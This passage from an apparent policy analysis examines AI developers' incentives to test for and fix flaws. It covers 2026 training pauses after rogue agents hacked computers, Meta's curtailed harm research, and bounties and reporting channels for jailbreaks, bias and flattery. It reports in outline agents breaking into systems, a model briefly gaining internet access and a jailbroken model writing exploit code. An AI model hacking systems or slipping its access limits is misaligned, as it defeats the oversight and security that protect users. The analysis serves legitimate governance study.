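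OpenAI gave two reasons: the attack, and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Under the framework, OpenAI will "halt further development" at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards, as quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). Some work on Astra continued under the strictest controls, but much of it stayed paused.

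The rating probably influenced the decision, since the company had written down in advance how it would respond. But the rating's effect is hard to separate from the attack's. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), though OpenAI's own post begins with the incident. Fortune described the pause as the company's first for safety reasons.

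OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checked. It paused a second time in September after a research model briefly got limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

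*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, one of them during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April, before those incidents came to light. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify.

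Both companies slowed down within weeks of each other, so each probably risked losing less business to the other. The danger was that models would break into computers, which security teams already knew how to describe. No company seems to have stopped a major training run because its chatbot flattered users or worked poorly for speakers of a dialect.

### Who can stop a release

Security teams got a formal say over launches earlier than most safety and ethics teams did. Microsoft's *Simplified Implementation of the Microsoft SDL* (2010), for example, describes a final security review before each release. If a product doesn't meet the requirements and the security adviser and product team can't agree on a compromise, the product can't be released. The team must fix the problem or ask senior executives for a decision.

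Under this system, an executive can overrule the adviser, but the product team has to ask for that, and the executive has to take responsibility for the decision. At OpenAI in April 2025, by contrast, the burden was on the staff with doubts, who had to persuade the company to give up a launch after the test results had come back favorable.

| Who raises the problem | What happens if nobody overrules them |
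|---|---|
| Microsoft's security reviewers, under the 2010 rules | The release waits |
| OpenAI's safety testers in April 2025, for a model that helped malicious users | The tests could block the launch |
| OpenAI's testers in April 2025, for flattery | The launch went ahead because user tests looked good |
| OpenAI's testers under the rules of May 2025, for personality or deception | The company can block the launch, with no fixed threshold |
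| OpenAI's monitoring teams since August 2026, for a likely breach of a critical security boundary | They are expected to pause the activity unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes |
| Meta's scam-ad team in early 2025 | It could act within a revenue limit that Meta says was not hard |

Safety teams therefore already have strong powers over some dangers, mainly misuse and cyberattacks. Ethics findings have the weakest position in the table. The 30-minute rule would be too drastic for most of them, because harm such as that from a chatbot that flatters people builds gradually, so a short delay matters less. A rule like Microsoft's would suit them better. It would set a minimum score on a test for flattery or for differences between dialects, and require a named executive to approve any exception.

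The company would have to choose the minimum score before it knew which product would fail. Otherwise a product team under pressure could argue for a lower minimum at every launch. Formal power also has limits when executives are determined to keep to a schedule. OpenAI's employees found this when they warned about monitoring and the tests went ahead anyway.

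## Why a company may choose not to investigate

A minimum score on a flattery test is useful only if somebody runs the test. A company that never measures how much its chatbot flatters people has no bad result to dispute, and can truthfully tell a court or a journalist that it knew of no problem.

Knowing about a problem can cost a company money. Under *negligence*, a company pays for harm if it took too little care, and a memo in which staff warned of the danger makes that easier for a victim's lawyer to prove. Some reporting duties, such as the one in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, apply only to problems the company knows about. Employees can also leak a finding. In the terms used earlier, writing a finding down can raise both p, the chance that people trace the problem to the company, and L, what the company then loses.

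A manager who expects an investigation to find a problem that is expensive to fix may prefer not to investigate. This leaves the problem in the product, and it may not protect the company legally, because courts can hold a company responsible for dangers it should have known about.

### When companies may keep bad results to themselves

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) modelled companies that don't know how dangerous their products are but can pay to find out. They compared a rule that makes companies publish what they learn with one that lets them keep it private. In the model, companies gather more information under the second rule, because they can use good results to win customers and withhold bad ones.

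Here is an example with invented numbers. Each of 300 companies sells a different product, and half of the products are safe. A product earns $14 million if its maker proves it safe and $4 million if customers know it is unsafe. Testing would cost 100 of the companies $1 million each, and the other 200 can't test at any reasonable price.

Suppose companies are allowed to keep their test results private. The 100 that can test do so, and about 50 get good results and publish them. The other 50 publish nothing, and neither do the 200 that never tested. Customers know that some of these 250 companies are hiding bad results but can't tell which. Only 100 of the 250 products (40%) are safe, so a product with no published result earns $8 million. A company that tests has an even chance of earning $14 million or $8 million. That averages $11 million, or $10 million after the $1 million cost of the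 test.

Now suppose companies must publish their results. Customers can infer that a company with no results hasn't tested, so its product earns $9 million, the average of $14 million and $4 million. A company that tests can expect the same average, minus the cost of the test.

| Rule | Expected profit if the company tests | Profit if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Companies may keep quiet | $10m | $8m |
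| Companies must publish | $8m | $9m |

When companies must publish their test results, none of them test, and customers learn nothing about any product, whereas customers could at least identify 50 safe products when companies were allowed to withhold results.

The result assumes that some companies can't test or find it too expensive. If all 300 could test for $1 million, they all would, and customers would treat silence as an admission of a bad result. It also assumes that companies can't prove they haven't tested, but that the government can find out whether they have. The example exaggerates the effect of compulsory publication. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a test has some value even when the company must publish the result, because the company can then set a better price, so companies would still run cheap tests. They conclude that either rule can be better for society, since compulsory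 publication makes better use of the information companies already have but leads them to gather less.

The model also leaves out fixes, which matter a great deal here. Suppose a company that finds a problem can pay to remove it and then prove that the product is safe. What the company does depends on the price of the fix:

| Cost of the fix | Companies may keep quiet | Companies must publish |
|---|---|---|
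| $2m | Tests and fixes | Tests and fixes |
| $7m | Tests, keeps quiet and doesn't fix | Tests and fixes |
| $9m | Tests, keeps quiet and doesn't fix | Doesn't test |

When the fix is cheap, as with finding A (the leak of one customer's chats to another), the company wants to know about the problem under either rule. Compulsory publication does more good when the fix costs $7 million, but at $9 million it leaves everyone ignorant of the problem, including the company. Finding B, the flattering chatbot, is probably closest to the $9 million case, because fixing it would also reduce revenue.

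Polinsky and Shavell found that negligence law doesn't change their result. Companies in their model take as much care as the law requires, so they never pay damages, and customers still bear the harm. But the model covers only the care a company takes before it learns the test result. Real plaintiffs can also point to a warning the company ignored, so negligence law probably discourages testing more than it does in the model.

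Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers in the model are then fully compensated and needn't worry about the risk, so it makes no difference whether companies have to publish their test results. The company still has a reason to test, because it wants to estimate what it will have to pay and set its price accordingly. If customers can protect themselves, for instance by taking a drug only with meals, the company gains by publishing bad results, because it will owe careful customers less compensation.

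### Penalties that discourage monitoring

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, described a related problem with employees' crimes. A US company can be guilty of a crime that a clerk or truck driver committed against its express instructions (Arlen and Kraakman 1997). Monitoring staff prevents some crimes but also uncovers others that prosecutors might never have found.

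Suppose employees commit ten offences a year, prosecutors learn of 10% of them, and the fine is $10 million each. The company's expected fines are $10 million a year. Monitoring reduces the number of offences to six but raises the chance that prosecutors learn of each one to 50%, because the company's own records become evidence. Expected fines rise to $30 million, so the company does better not to monitor. Doubling the fine makes the problem worse, since monitoring would then add $40 million to expected fines instead of $20 million. But if the fine fell to $2 million for companies that monitor and report what they find, expected fines would be $6 million, and monitoring would save the company money if it cost less than $4 million a year.

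Hamdani and Klement argue that harsh penalties can also discourage monitoring in professional firms such as Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after a criminal conviction. Few findings about chatbots involve crimes, but the argument applies whenever looking for a problem makes a company more likely to be penalized for it.

### Meta's research on young users

The best-documented example concerns social media. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal used documents from former employee Frances Haugen to report on Meta's internal research into Instagram's effects on teenage girls. That month Mark Zuckerberg asked senior managers whether Meta should stop researching harm to users' mental health, according to Hughes and Swift's *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (2026). 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* quotes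 an email in which he wrote that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff" and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them". He also thought Meta attracted criticism because it reported more child abuse material than Apple did, which made the problem look worse on its platforms.

9to5Mac replied that Apple has less to study because it doesn't run a social network. That is a good reason for Meta to do the research, but Zuckerberg was probably right about the incentives, since outsiders rarely punish a company for a study it never ran. Leaks also have much the same effect as compulsory publication in Polinsky and Shavell's model, because a company that expects bad results to get out has less to gain from research.

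Meta had halted at least one awkward study before Haugen's disclosures. In November 2025 Reuters described court filings by US school districts suing the company. According to the filings, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on a project called Mercury, and found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta then called off further work. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the study's method was flawed. This is plausible, because participants knew they had given up Facebook, and bad press about the company could have influenced their answers. But Meta could have designed a better study if it wanted to know the answer.

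Jason Sattizahn, a researcher at Meta from 2018 to 2024, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company controlled its research much more tightly after the 2021 disclosures (*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, 2025). He said that researchers on sensitive subjects needed a lawyer's approval at every stage, and that Meta had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them. In one of his studies, 44% of people using Meta's virtual reality headsets reported harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. He said Meta then removed questions about emotional and psychological harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. Cayce Savage, who had specialised in youth safety at Meta, testified that the company told her not to study what kinds of harm children were experiencing (WCPO, *Whistleblowers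 say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms*).

Meta called the central claims "nonsense", according to MyJoyOnline. A spokesperson also said that the whistleblowers had cherry-picked their examples and that Meta had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues related to its virtual reality division, as quoted in TechYes' *Meta whistleblowers hearing virtual reality*. That number is evidence against a general ban on such research, but it doesn't address Sattizahn's complaint about the questions Meta took out.

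Four documents from the District of Columbia's lawsuit against Meta support part of his account. They date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already facing lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. In the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, Judge Yvonne Williams wrote that Meta's lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" research to reduce the company's liability. In two of the documents, researchers passed on advice to take out material showing that Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable, because government investigators could use it. Meta didn't dispute what the messages said. In Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025), the company said that these were "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings.

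Lawyers' advice is normally confidential, but Williams ordered Meta to hand over the documents because she found probable cause to believe that it had used the advice for misconduct. She didn't decide whether it had. Two California courts considered the same documents in January 2026 and disagreed with her. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta, says one of those courts found that versions of the research from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. In July the District's appeals court declined to overturn Williams's ruling, finding no "clear and indisputable error" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

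The other California court held that a lawyer's advice about the direction of a company's future research stays confidential, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. This matters more for incentives than the dispute over the four documents, because a company that faces a lawsuit can't legally destroy a damaging study, but it can usually decide not to start one and keep its lawyers' advice on that decision secret.

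Lawyers do have a legitimate part in reviewing research. The Chamber gives the example of a draft that presents one employee's speculation as the company's conclusion, which a lawyer may reasonably want to correct. Removing data is harder to defend. At a trial in August 2026, US states revealed that Instagram's lawyers had taken data out of a presentation on teenagers' safety before its chief executive saw it, to reduce his "litigation exposure risk", according to Law360's *'News To Me'*. He testified that this was news to him. If so, the lawyers had protected him from liability by keeping him from information he needed to do his job. (A later section covers Meta's 2026 settlement.)

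### Whether AI developers do the same

The evidence about AI models is much thinner. In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. At least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was under pressure to act as an advocate for the company. OpenAI replied that it had expanded its economic research and hired a chief economist. The case is only indirect evidence, because the dispute was mainly about publishing results, and job losses across an economy aren't a flaw in one product. But researchers who expect their company to shelve unwelcome results may stop looking for them.

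Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of liability may lead AI developers to ignore reports of jailbreaks. They cite legal scholars who warn that a developer may avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. This could explain why xAI never properly answered Barton-Cooper's report. Having too few staff to read the reports would explain it equally well, and no known internal document settles the question.

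AI companies have also published results that could hurt them in court. OpenAI, for example, released its estimate of how many users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and worked on the study of ChatGPT's heaviest users. So OpenAI probably doesn't avoid all research into harm. But it could still avoid particular questions, as Sattizahn says Meta did, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

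### Giving companies a reason to look

The most direct remedy is to make companies test. Polinsky and Shavell write that if the government could perfectly control what companies investigate, it should also make them publish the results, because publication could no longer discourage testing. In the example, a duty to test and publish would cost each of the 100 companies about $1 million, and customers would learn which of the companies' products were unsafe.

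But regulators have to know what to ask for. Polinsky and Shavell mention a US rule that requires manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Another requires testing how mattresses withstand a flame, but not whether the smoke is toxic. A rule could easily require AI companies to compare answers across dialects, which would help with finding C, the worse answers to speakers of a minority dialect. But it would not help with problems that nobody has thought of yet.

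Strict liability makes ignorance less useful to a company, because victims don't have to prove that the company was careless. But they generally still have to prove that the product harmed them, and an internal study could help them do that. Strict liability also gives a company little reason to investigate problems where the loss to each person is too small to be worth a lawsuit.

A government can also reduce the penalty for companies that find and report their own violations. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted the best-known policy of this kind in response to complaints from companies that had paid fines for violations their own audits had uncovered. Colorado, for example, fined the brewer Coors over air pollution that the company had discovered itself. Several states then let companies keep their environmental audits out of court, and others considered immunity for companies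 that reported and corrected violations, according to *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004).

The EPA chose reduced penalties instead, in a policy it issued in 1995 and revised in 2000. A company can avoid the punitive part of the fine if it finds a violation through regular audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days. If it finds the violation another way but meets the other conditions, the EPA cuts that part by 75%. The EPA can still take back whatever the company saved by breaking the rule, and the policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. NMFRC's *Looking for Trouble* points out that the policy is a formal statement of how the agency will treat companies that come forward, not a law.

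The evidence on the policy is mixed. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that reported violations and committed to policing themselves later complied better and improved their environmental performance. Regulators also shifted their attention away from these companies, apparently with good reason. But companies chose whether to take part, so those that did may have been improving already. An earlier version of the paper found strong evidence of these benefits at facilities with clean records, but no evidence of them at facilities with a history of problems.

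Companies also tend to report relatively minor violations. In *Big field, small potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations disclosed under the policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations were more likely to concern paperwork than pollution. Companies may be hiding the serious violations, or their audits may be better at finding missing forms. Other research found that companies mostly come forward when they fear getting caught, so a discount on fines can't replace inspections.

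A similar policy for AI would work best where the law already sets clear rules and penalties, as it does for leaks of personal data. A developer that discovers its chatbot flatters people may not have broken any rule, in which case there is no fine to reduce. The policy would have to reduce something else, such as damages in a lawsuit, which would leave victims with less money.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for outside researchers and auditors, rather than for companies that report themselves. It would protect people who test models in good faith from lawsuits and from losing their accounts, as long as they disclose flaws responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Developers could promise most of this in their terms of service before any law required it. Outsiders could then study questions that a company had chosen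 to avoid, which would make it harder for the company to remain ignorant.

Brundage and colleagues are much warier of shielding developers themselves from liability. They warn that a broad shield in return for a shallow audit by unqualified people would leave almost everyone worse off. The EPA's policy supports their caution, since it reduces fines only after a company has reported and corrected a specific violation.

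## Bug bounties and reporting channels for AI flaws

Protecting outside testers achieves little if nobody acts on what they find. A researcher who shows that a chatbot gives worse answers to speakers of a minority dialect (finding C) needs a company that will accept the report, judge it fairly and have some reason to fix the problem. Bug bounties work well for security flaws, which most companies already want to fix. Some AI developers now run them for safety problems too, and a few organisations have tried them for bias. These programmes produce findings, but they seem to force an expensive fix only when the finder can publish or somebody outside the company can insist on the fix.

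### Adapting a security bounty

The most obvious change is a wider scope, since few AI companies say they accept reports about jailbreaks or discrimination. OpenAI went further than most in March 2026, when it opened a safety bounty for problems that aren't security vulnerabilities, such as an AI agent taking a harmful action. It may also pay for other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition would probably exclude findings B (the flattering chatbot) and C, because fixing either would likely require retraining the model.

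A bounty for AI flaws also needs a different standard of proof, because a single bad answer shows little. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* recommends that reports about a model's answers include how often the bad answers occur for relevant prompts.

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot 1,000 questions in standard English and again in the dialect, and it gets 80% right in standard English and 76% in the dialect. If the two sets of answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.4 to 7.6 percentage points. With 100 questions and the same percentages, it would run from about −7.5 to 15.5, and the company could fairly reply that the report hadn't established a gap.

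Asking for figures like these might also discourage careless reports. Anyone can get a chatbot to say something wrong, so a channel open to reports of bad answers could fill up quickly. Even security bounties are struggling with volume. Google froze its bounty for open-source software amid a flood of poorly researched, AI-written reports, according to *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026).

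The tester in the example would want to send the 2,000 questions with a script, but a developer's terms of service may forbid automated data collection. Longpre and Appel therefore want developers to offer researchers a legal safe harbour unless there is evidence that the researchers broke the rules for testing. Anthropic offers a similar safe harbour in its security bounty, although it alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. The bounty excludes jailbreaks and harmful content. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that such exclusions leave it unclear whether the safe harbour protects people who test for harmful answers, which usually breaks a developer's usage policies.

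A company can't exempt people who report flaws from criminal law. Possessing sexual images of children can be a crime even if an AI model generated them, so someone who finds that a model produces them can't safely attach them to a report. Longpre and colleagues found that few of the 12 reporting systems they compared gave any guidance on this.

### Bias bounties

*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) reports a November 2024 search for programmes that paid outsiders to find bias in AI systems. The search found five, all time-limited contests run by US organisations, with published prize pools of $7,000 to $24,000. Some hardly resembled a bug bounty. The non-profit Bias Buccaneers asked participants to build a model that labelled faces by skin tone, age and perceived gender, and one contest by Humane Intelligence, another non-profit, was about where to plant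 trees in India. Only Twitter (now X) had run a contest on its own product.

Twitter's contest followed complaints in 2020 that its photo-cropping tool was racially biased. The company studied the tool, published its analysis and partly withdrew the tool. In 2021 it gave outsiders the model and code and offered prizes for showing harms that its own study had missed. Participants had one week to explain the harm, supply code that reproduced it, and suggest a score for their own entry using Twitter's rubric.

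Under the rubric, entries first earned points for the type of harm. Harm from ordinary photos earned more than harm that required a doctored image, and stereotyping, denigration or underrepresentation earned more than psychological, economic or reputational damage. Four judges then multiplied these points by other ratings, including how severe the harm was, how many users it affected and how convincingly the entry demonstrated it. For harm from ordinary photos, they also considered how likely it was; for harm from doctored photos, they considered how easily someone could cause it.

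Twitter paid $3,500 for first place, $1,000 for second and $500 for third, plus $1,000 each for the most innovative and most generalisable entries. About 25 other participants won nothing. The organisers said entries covered many biases besides race and gender, and that some participants had no background in machine learning.

The rubric was a serious attempt to score bias, which the standard security score rates as zero. But the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harm from AI, objected that counting affected users discourages people from looking for harm to small groups, such as trans people. Finding C would lose points for the same reason. The League also criticised Twitter for keeping the winners' scores secret, which made the rubric harder for others to adopt, and for giving nothing to the users who first raised the problem.

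Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, praised the experiment but called the cropping tool "relatively unimportant" compared with the algorithms Twitter kept closed, which choose posts and target ads. The contest, which Twitter never repeated, posed little risk to the company because it had already published the tool's flaws and partly withdrawn the tool. For the same reason, the contest isn't evidence that a bias bounty makes a company fix anything.

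The US Defense Department's 2024 contest was closer to what finding C would need. Participants questioned a language model through a chat window and didn't have to write code. Keith Hoodlet won the $9,000 first prize after showing, among other things, that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men. The department had announced a second contest, but Kucenko and colleagues found no sign of it.

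The research firm Forrester had predicted that many large companies would offer bias bounties in 2022. Kucenko and colleagues list reasons companies might not want to. A bounty can look like an admission of bias, the press may report the flaws instead of the effort to find them, and checking reports takes a lot of work. The company may also learn that it has to rebuild the model or withdraw it. Kayser-Bril adds that the people harmed by bias aren't paying customers and that regulators rarely enforce the rules.

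One proposal would make flaws easier to fix. In a scheme by Globus-Harris and colleagues, contestants submit a group for which a model works badly, together with a better model for that group. An algorithm checks the improvement on data the contestants haven't seen, then merges the two models without making the results worse for anyone else. The reward depends on the size of the group and of the improvement. The researchers tried the scheme with 83 students. It can't correct for data the company never collected, and it is better suited to models that make predictions than to chatbots that write long answers. Basing the reward partly on group size also repeats the weakness in Twitter's rubric.

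### What today's programmes pay

The table compares the most that a single finding or entry can earn, or could in the two bias contests.

| Programme | Top reward | Who can take part | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | $172,000 | Anyone | Security vulnerabilities |
| Google, main security bounty | $101,010 | Anyone | Security vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI, biology | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks |
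| Anthropic, model safety | $35,000 | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks in biology |
| US Defense Department, 2024 | $9,000 | The US public | Bias in a language model |
| OpenAI, safety | $7,500 | Anyone | Mainly hijacked or misbehaving agents, leaks of company information and evasion of account controls |
| Twitter, 2021 | $3,500 | Anyone with a HackerOne account | Harm from photo cropping |
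| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks | Nothing | Anyone | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 |

OpenAI's top security reward is $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), about 25 times Twitter's entire prize pool. The gap between typical payments is probably much smaller. OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 for finding a flaw that would have exposed its Slack messages. Its safety bounty pays its maximum of $7,500 for severe problems that testers can reproduce consistently, and the finder must also recommend a remedy (Briefly, *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*).

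Rewards for jailbreaks are rising. OpenAI (2026) doubled its biology reward from $25,000 in July and made the programme permanent. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in 2024, less than half of what it offers now. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the security company is offering $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading models. No one has offered comparable rewards for finding bias. Companies pay most for flaws that could hurt them directly, and then for the jailbreaks most likely to cause a catastrophe.

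Google's AI bounty is open to anyone and covers three of the four kinds of prompt attack Google defines. Google sends reports of harmful content to other channels and doesn't pay for them.

Each developer grades the reports it receives. Google's staff work from a published table of rewards, but Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* refers to an internal rubric and the company's "sole criteria and discretion". Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to play down a jailbreak that worked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. A developer could still overrule the expert, but only with its leaders' approval, and it would publish how often it did so.

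### The case for and against secrecy

Participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology bounties must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's lets them say that the programme exists and that they are part of it, but they need permission to reveal any jailbreak, even one the company has fixed. The agreement for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which preceded its current programme, covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

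Some of this secrecy is sensible. A working jailbreak could help someone build a biological weapon, and even one that has been blocked may contain clues to another that still works. But agreements this broad also hide facts of little use to an attacker, such as how many jailbreaks people reported and how long the company took to block them.

Confidentiality agreements may also leave other companies' models exposed. A universal jailbreak for one model often works on others, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether a finder who has signed an agreement may warn the other developers. A finder whose report the company rejects has no recourse. Some researchers refuse to sign and post their jailbreaks on social media, which the agreements are meant to prevent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping the prompts and harmful answers secret but letting finders describe their work in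 general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also let finders tell governments and other affected developers.

Anthropic already accepts similar terms for ordinary security flaws. Under its security bounty, it supports publication once it and the finder have agreed on the timing, and it says it will never stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to others. When Anthropic finds flaws in other organisations' software, it aims to publish the details after 30 or 45 days, depending on severity.

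People outside Anthropic's biology bounty who find a universal jailbreak in this area can report it through a form on the company's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page, though Anthropic doesn't promise them payment or a reply.

Non-disclosure agreements also weaken a company's incentive to fix what it learns. The company gets the finding, but p, the chance that the problem becomes public, barely rises. It will still fix whatever it would have fixed without public pressure. However, Polinsky and Shavell's model suggests that if companies had to publish every finding, some would stop running bounties. Delayed publication might be a reasonable compromise, because it gives the company time to act but doesn't let it keep the report secret.

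### The Fable 5 channel

Anthropic adopted much more open terms for cyber jailbreaks in the summer of 2026, after the US government forced it to withdraw Claude Fable 5. It had released the model on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then got past the safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, the first time it had used export controls in this way. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it shut the model off for everyone.

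The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic called it narrow, while the administration stressed that it came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. The company still added its stronger filter, which blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users got the model back the next day.

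Anthropic then opened its public channel for cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne. Finders don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they can publish the jailbreak and report it to other developers. The company also said it was setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale as well. Anthropic published an early version with five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four points:

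- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- how many kinds of target or attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the assessors stop there and rate it CJS-0. Otherwise, the four scores set a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a high rating, but it would be rated CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

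The ban on lowering a level makes it harder for a developer to play down a report, although the developer can still choose low scores at the start. CNAS proposes that government agencies reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess it. Neither approach would help with findings B and C, which are of no use to an attacker and would both rate CJS-0. Rating them would require a scale based on harm to users.

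The timing supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's view that Anthropic responded to outside pressure, since the channel opened only after the government had acted. The difference between its cyber and biology terms may also be partly due to custom, since the software industry is used to publishing flaws and biologists have no similar practice for weapons. But if CNAS is right, a report from Amazon's researchers wasn't enough by itself to get an immediate fix. The government made delay very expensive by taking Anthropic's newest model off the market for almost three weeks. It is unlikely to do the same because a model flatters its users.

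### Whether larger rewards bring better reports

Anthropic's cyber channel doesn't pay for reports, so it may miss some of the best ones. In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main security bounty from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the 18 months before the change with the six months after it.

Google's reviewers give a special mark to bug reports of exceptional quality. After Google raised the rewards in one of its bounty programs, bugs with this mark rose from 1.5 to 4.67 a month, and the average payment for one rose from about $5,100 to $13,000. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase in these bugs, each additional one cost Google roughly $17,000. Two other Google bounty programs that hadn't changed their rewards had no significant increase.

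The total number of bugs also rose by about 37%, but the statistical tests didn't clearly link that to the rewards. The number of newcomers barely changed, although a few were far more productive than earlier newcomers. Experienced participants also found more of the most valuable bugs. Higher pay therefore seems to attract experts and direct them to harder problems, without drawing in many more people.

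Most of the researchers work for Google, and they caution that other events may explain part of the change. The study ends before AI tools became common in bug hunting, and it measures only what people found, not whether Google fixed anything sooner. Its results probably apply to jailbreaks, which take similar skill, but may apply less well to finding C, which speakers of the dialect might notice long before a professional would. Kucenko and colleagues found that the winners of bias contests mostly had technical backgrounds, even where anyone could enter, so simpler forms might reach more of the people affected than larger prizes would.

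### One report for every developer

Someone who finds the same flaw in several chatbots currently has to report it to each company. The forms that Longpre and colleagues compared had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Most had a field for the model's name but not for other details developers need, such as the version or whether the person had used it through a website or another company's product.

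Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form, to deal with these problems. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The form accepts reports of every kind of flaw, so B and C both qualify. The finder first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. These answers determine which questions come next, and only six fields are compulsory. The finder can then send the report to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases at once, or download it.

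FLARE-AI solves the problem of where to send a report, but the developers who receive the report don't have to act on it. FLARE-AI's creators haven't yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Some researchers want an organisation that would do more than forward reports. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls for standard flaw reports, broad disclosure programmes with legal safe harbours, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. Longpre and Appel describe that system as a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would set publication dates for sensitive flaws and help settle requests for more time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar clearing house for jailbreaks. It would vet submitters, grade each jailbreak on a common scale, and tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies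 at the same time. Finders would get a reward and could publish after a limited period.

The clearing house would also publish how many jailbreaks people had found in each model, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them. This may be the most useful part of the proposal, because it would put pressure on slow developers without giving attackers the details. Even a well-connected tester has little leverage now. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers listen to Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, but dispute how severe the problems are, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act. Publishing similar figures for flattery and dialect gaps would let customers compare companies on problems they can't easily see.

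A clearing house would also have problems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to pay for the rewards, but the Algorithmic Justice League has warned that bounty platforms may suppress findings because the companies are their customers. Public funding would reduce that risk. A central store of unfixed jailbreaks would also be a target for attackers, a problem FLARE-AI avoids by not keeping reports. For finding B, the staff would first have to decide how much agreement counts as flattery, and the developer could reject their answer. The staff could publicly report that the company had left the problem alone for a year, but only customers, regulators or courts could make that inaction expensive.

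## Independent audits

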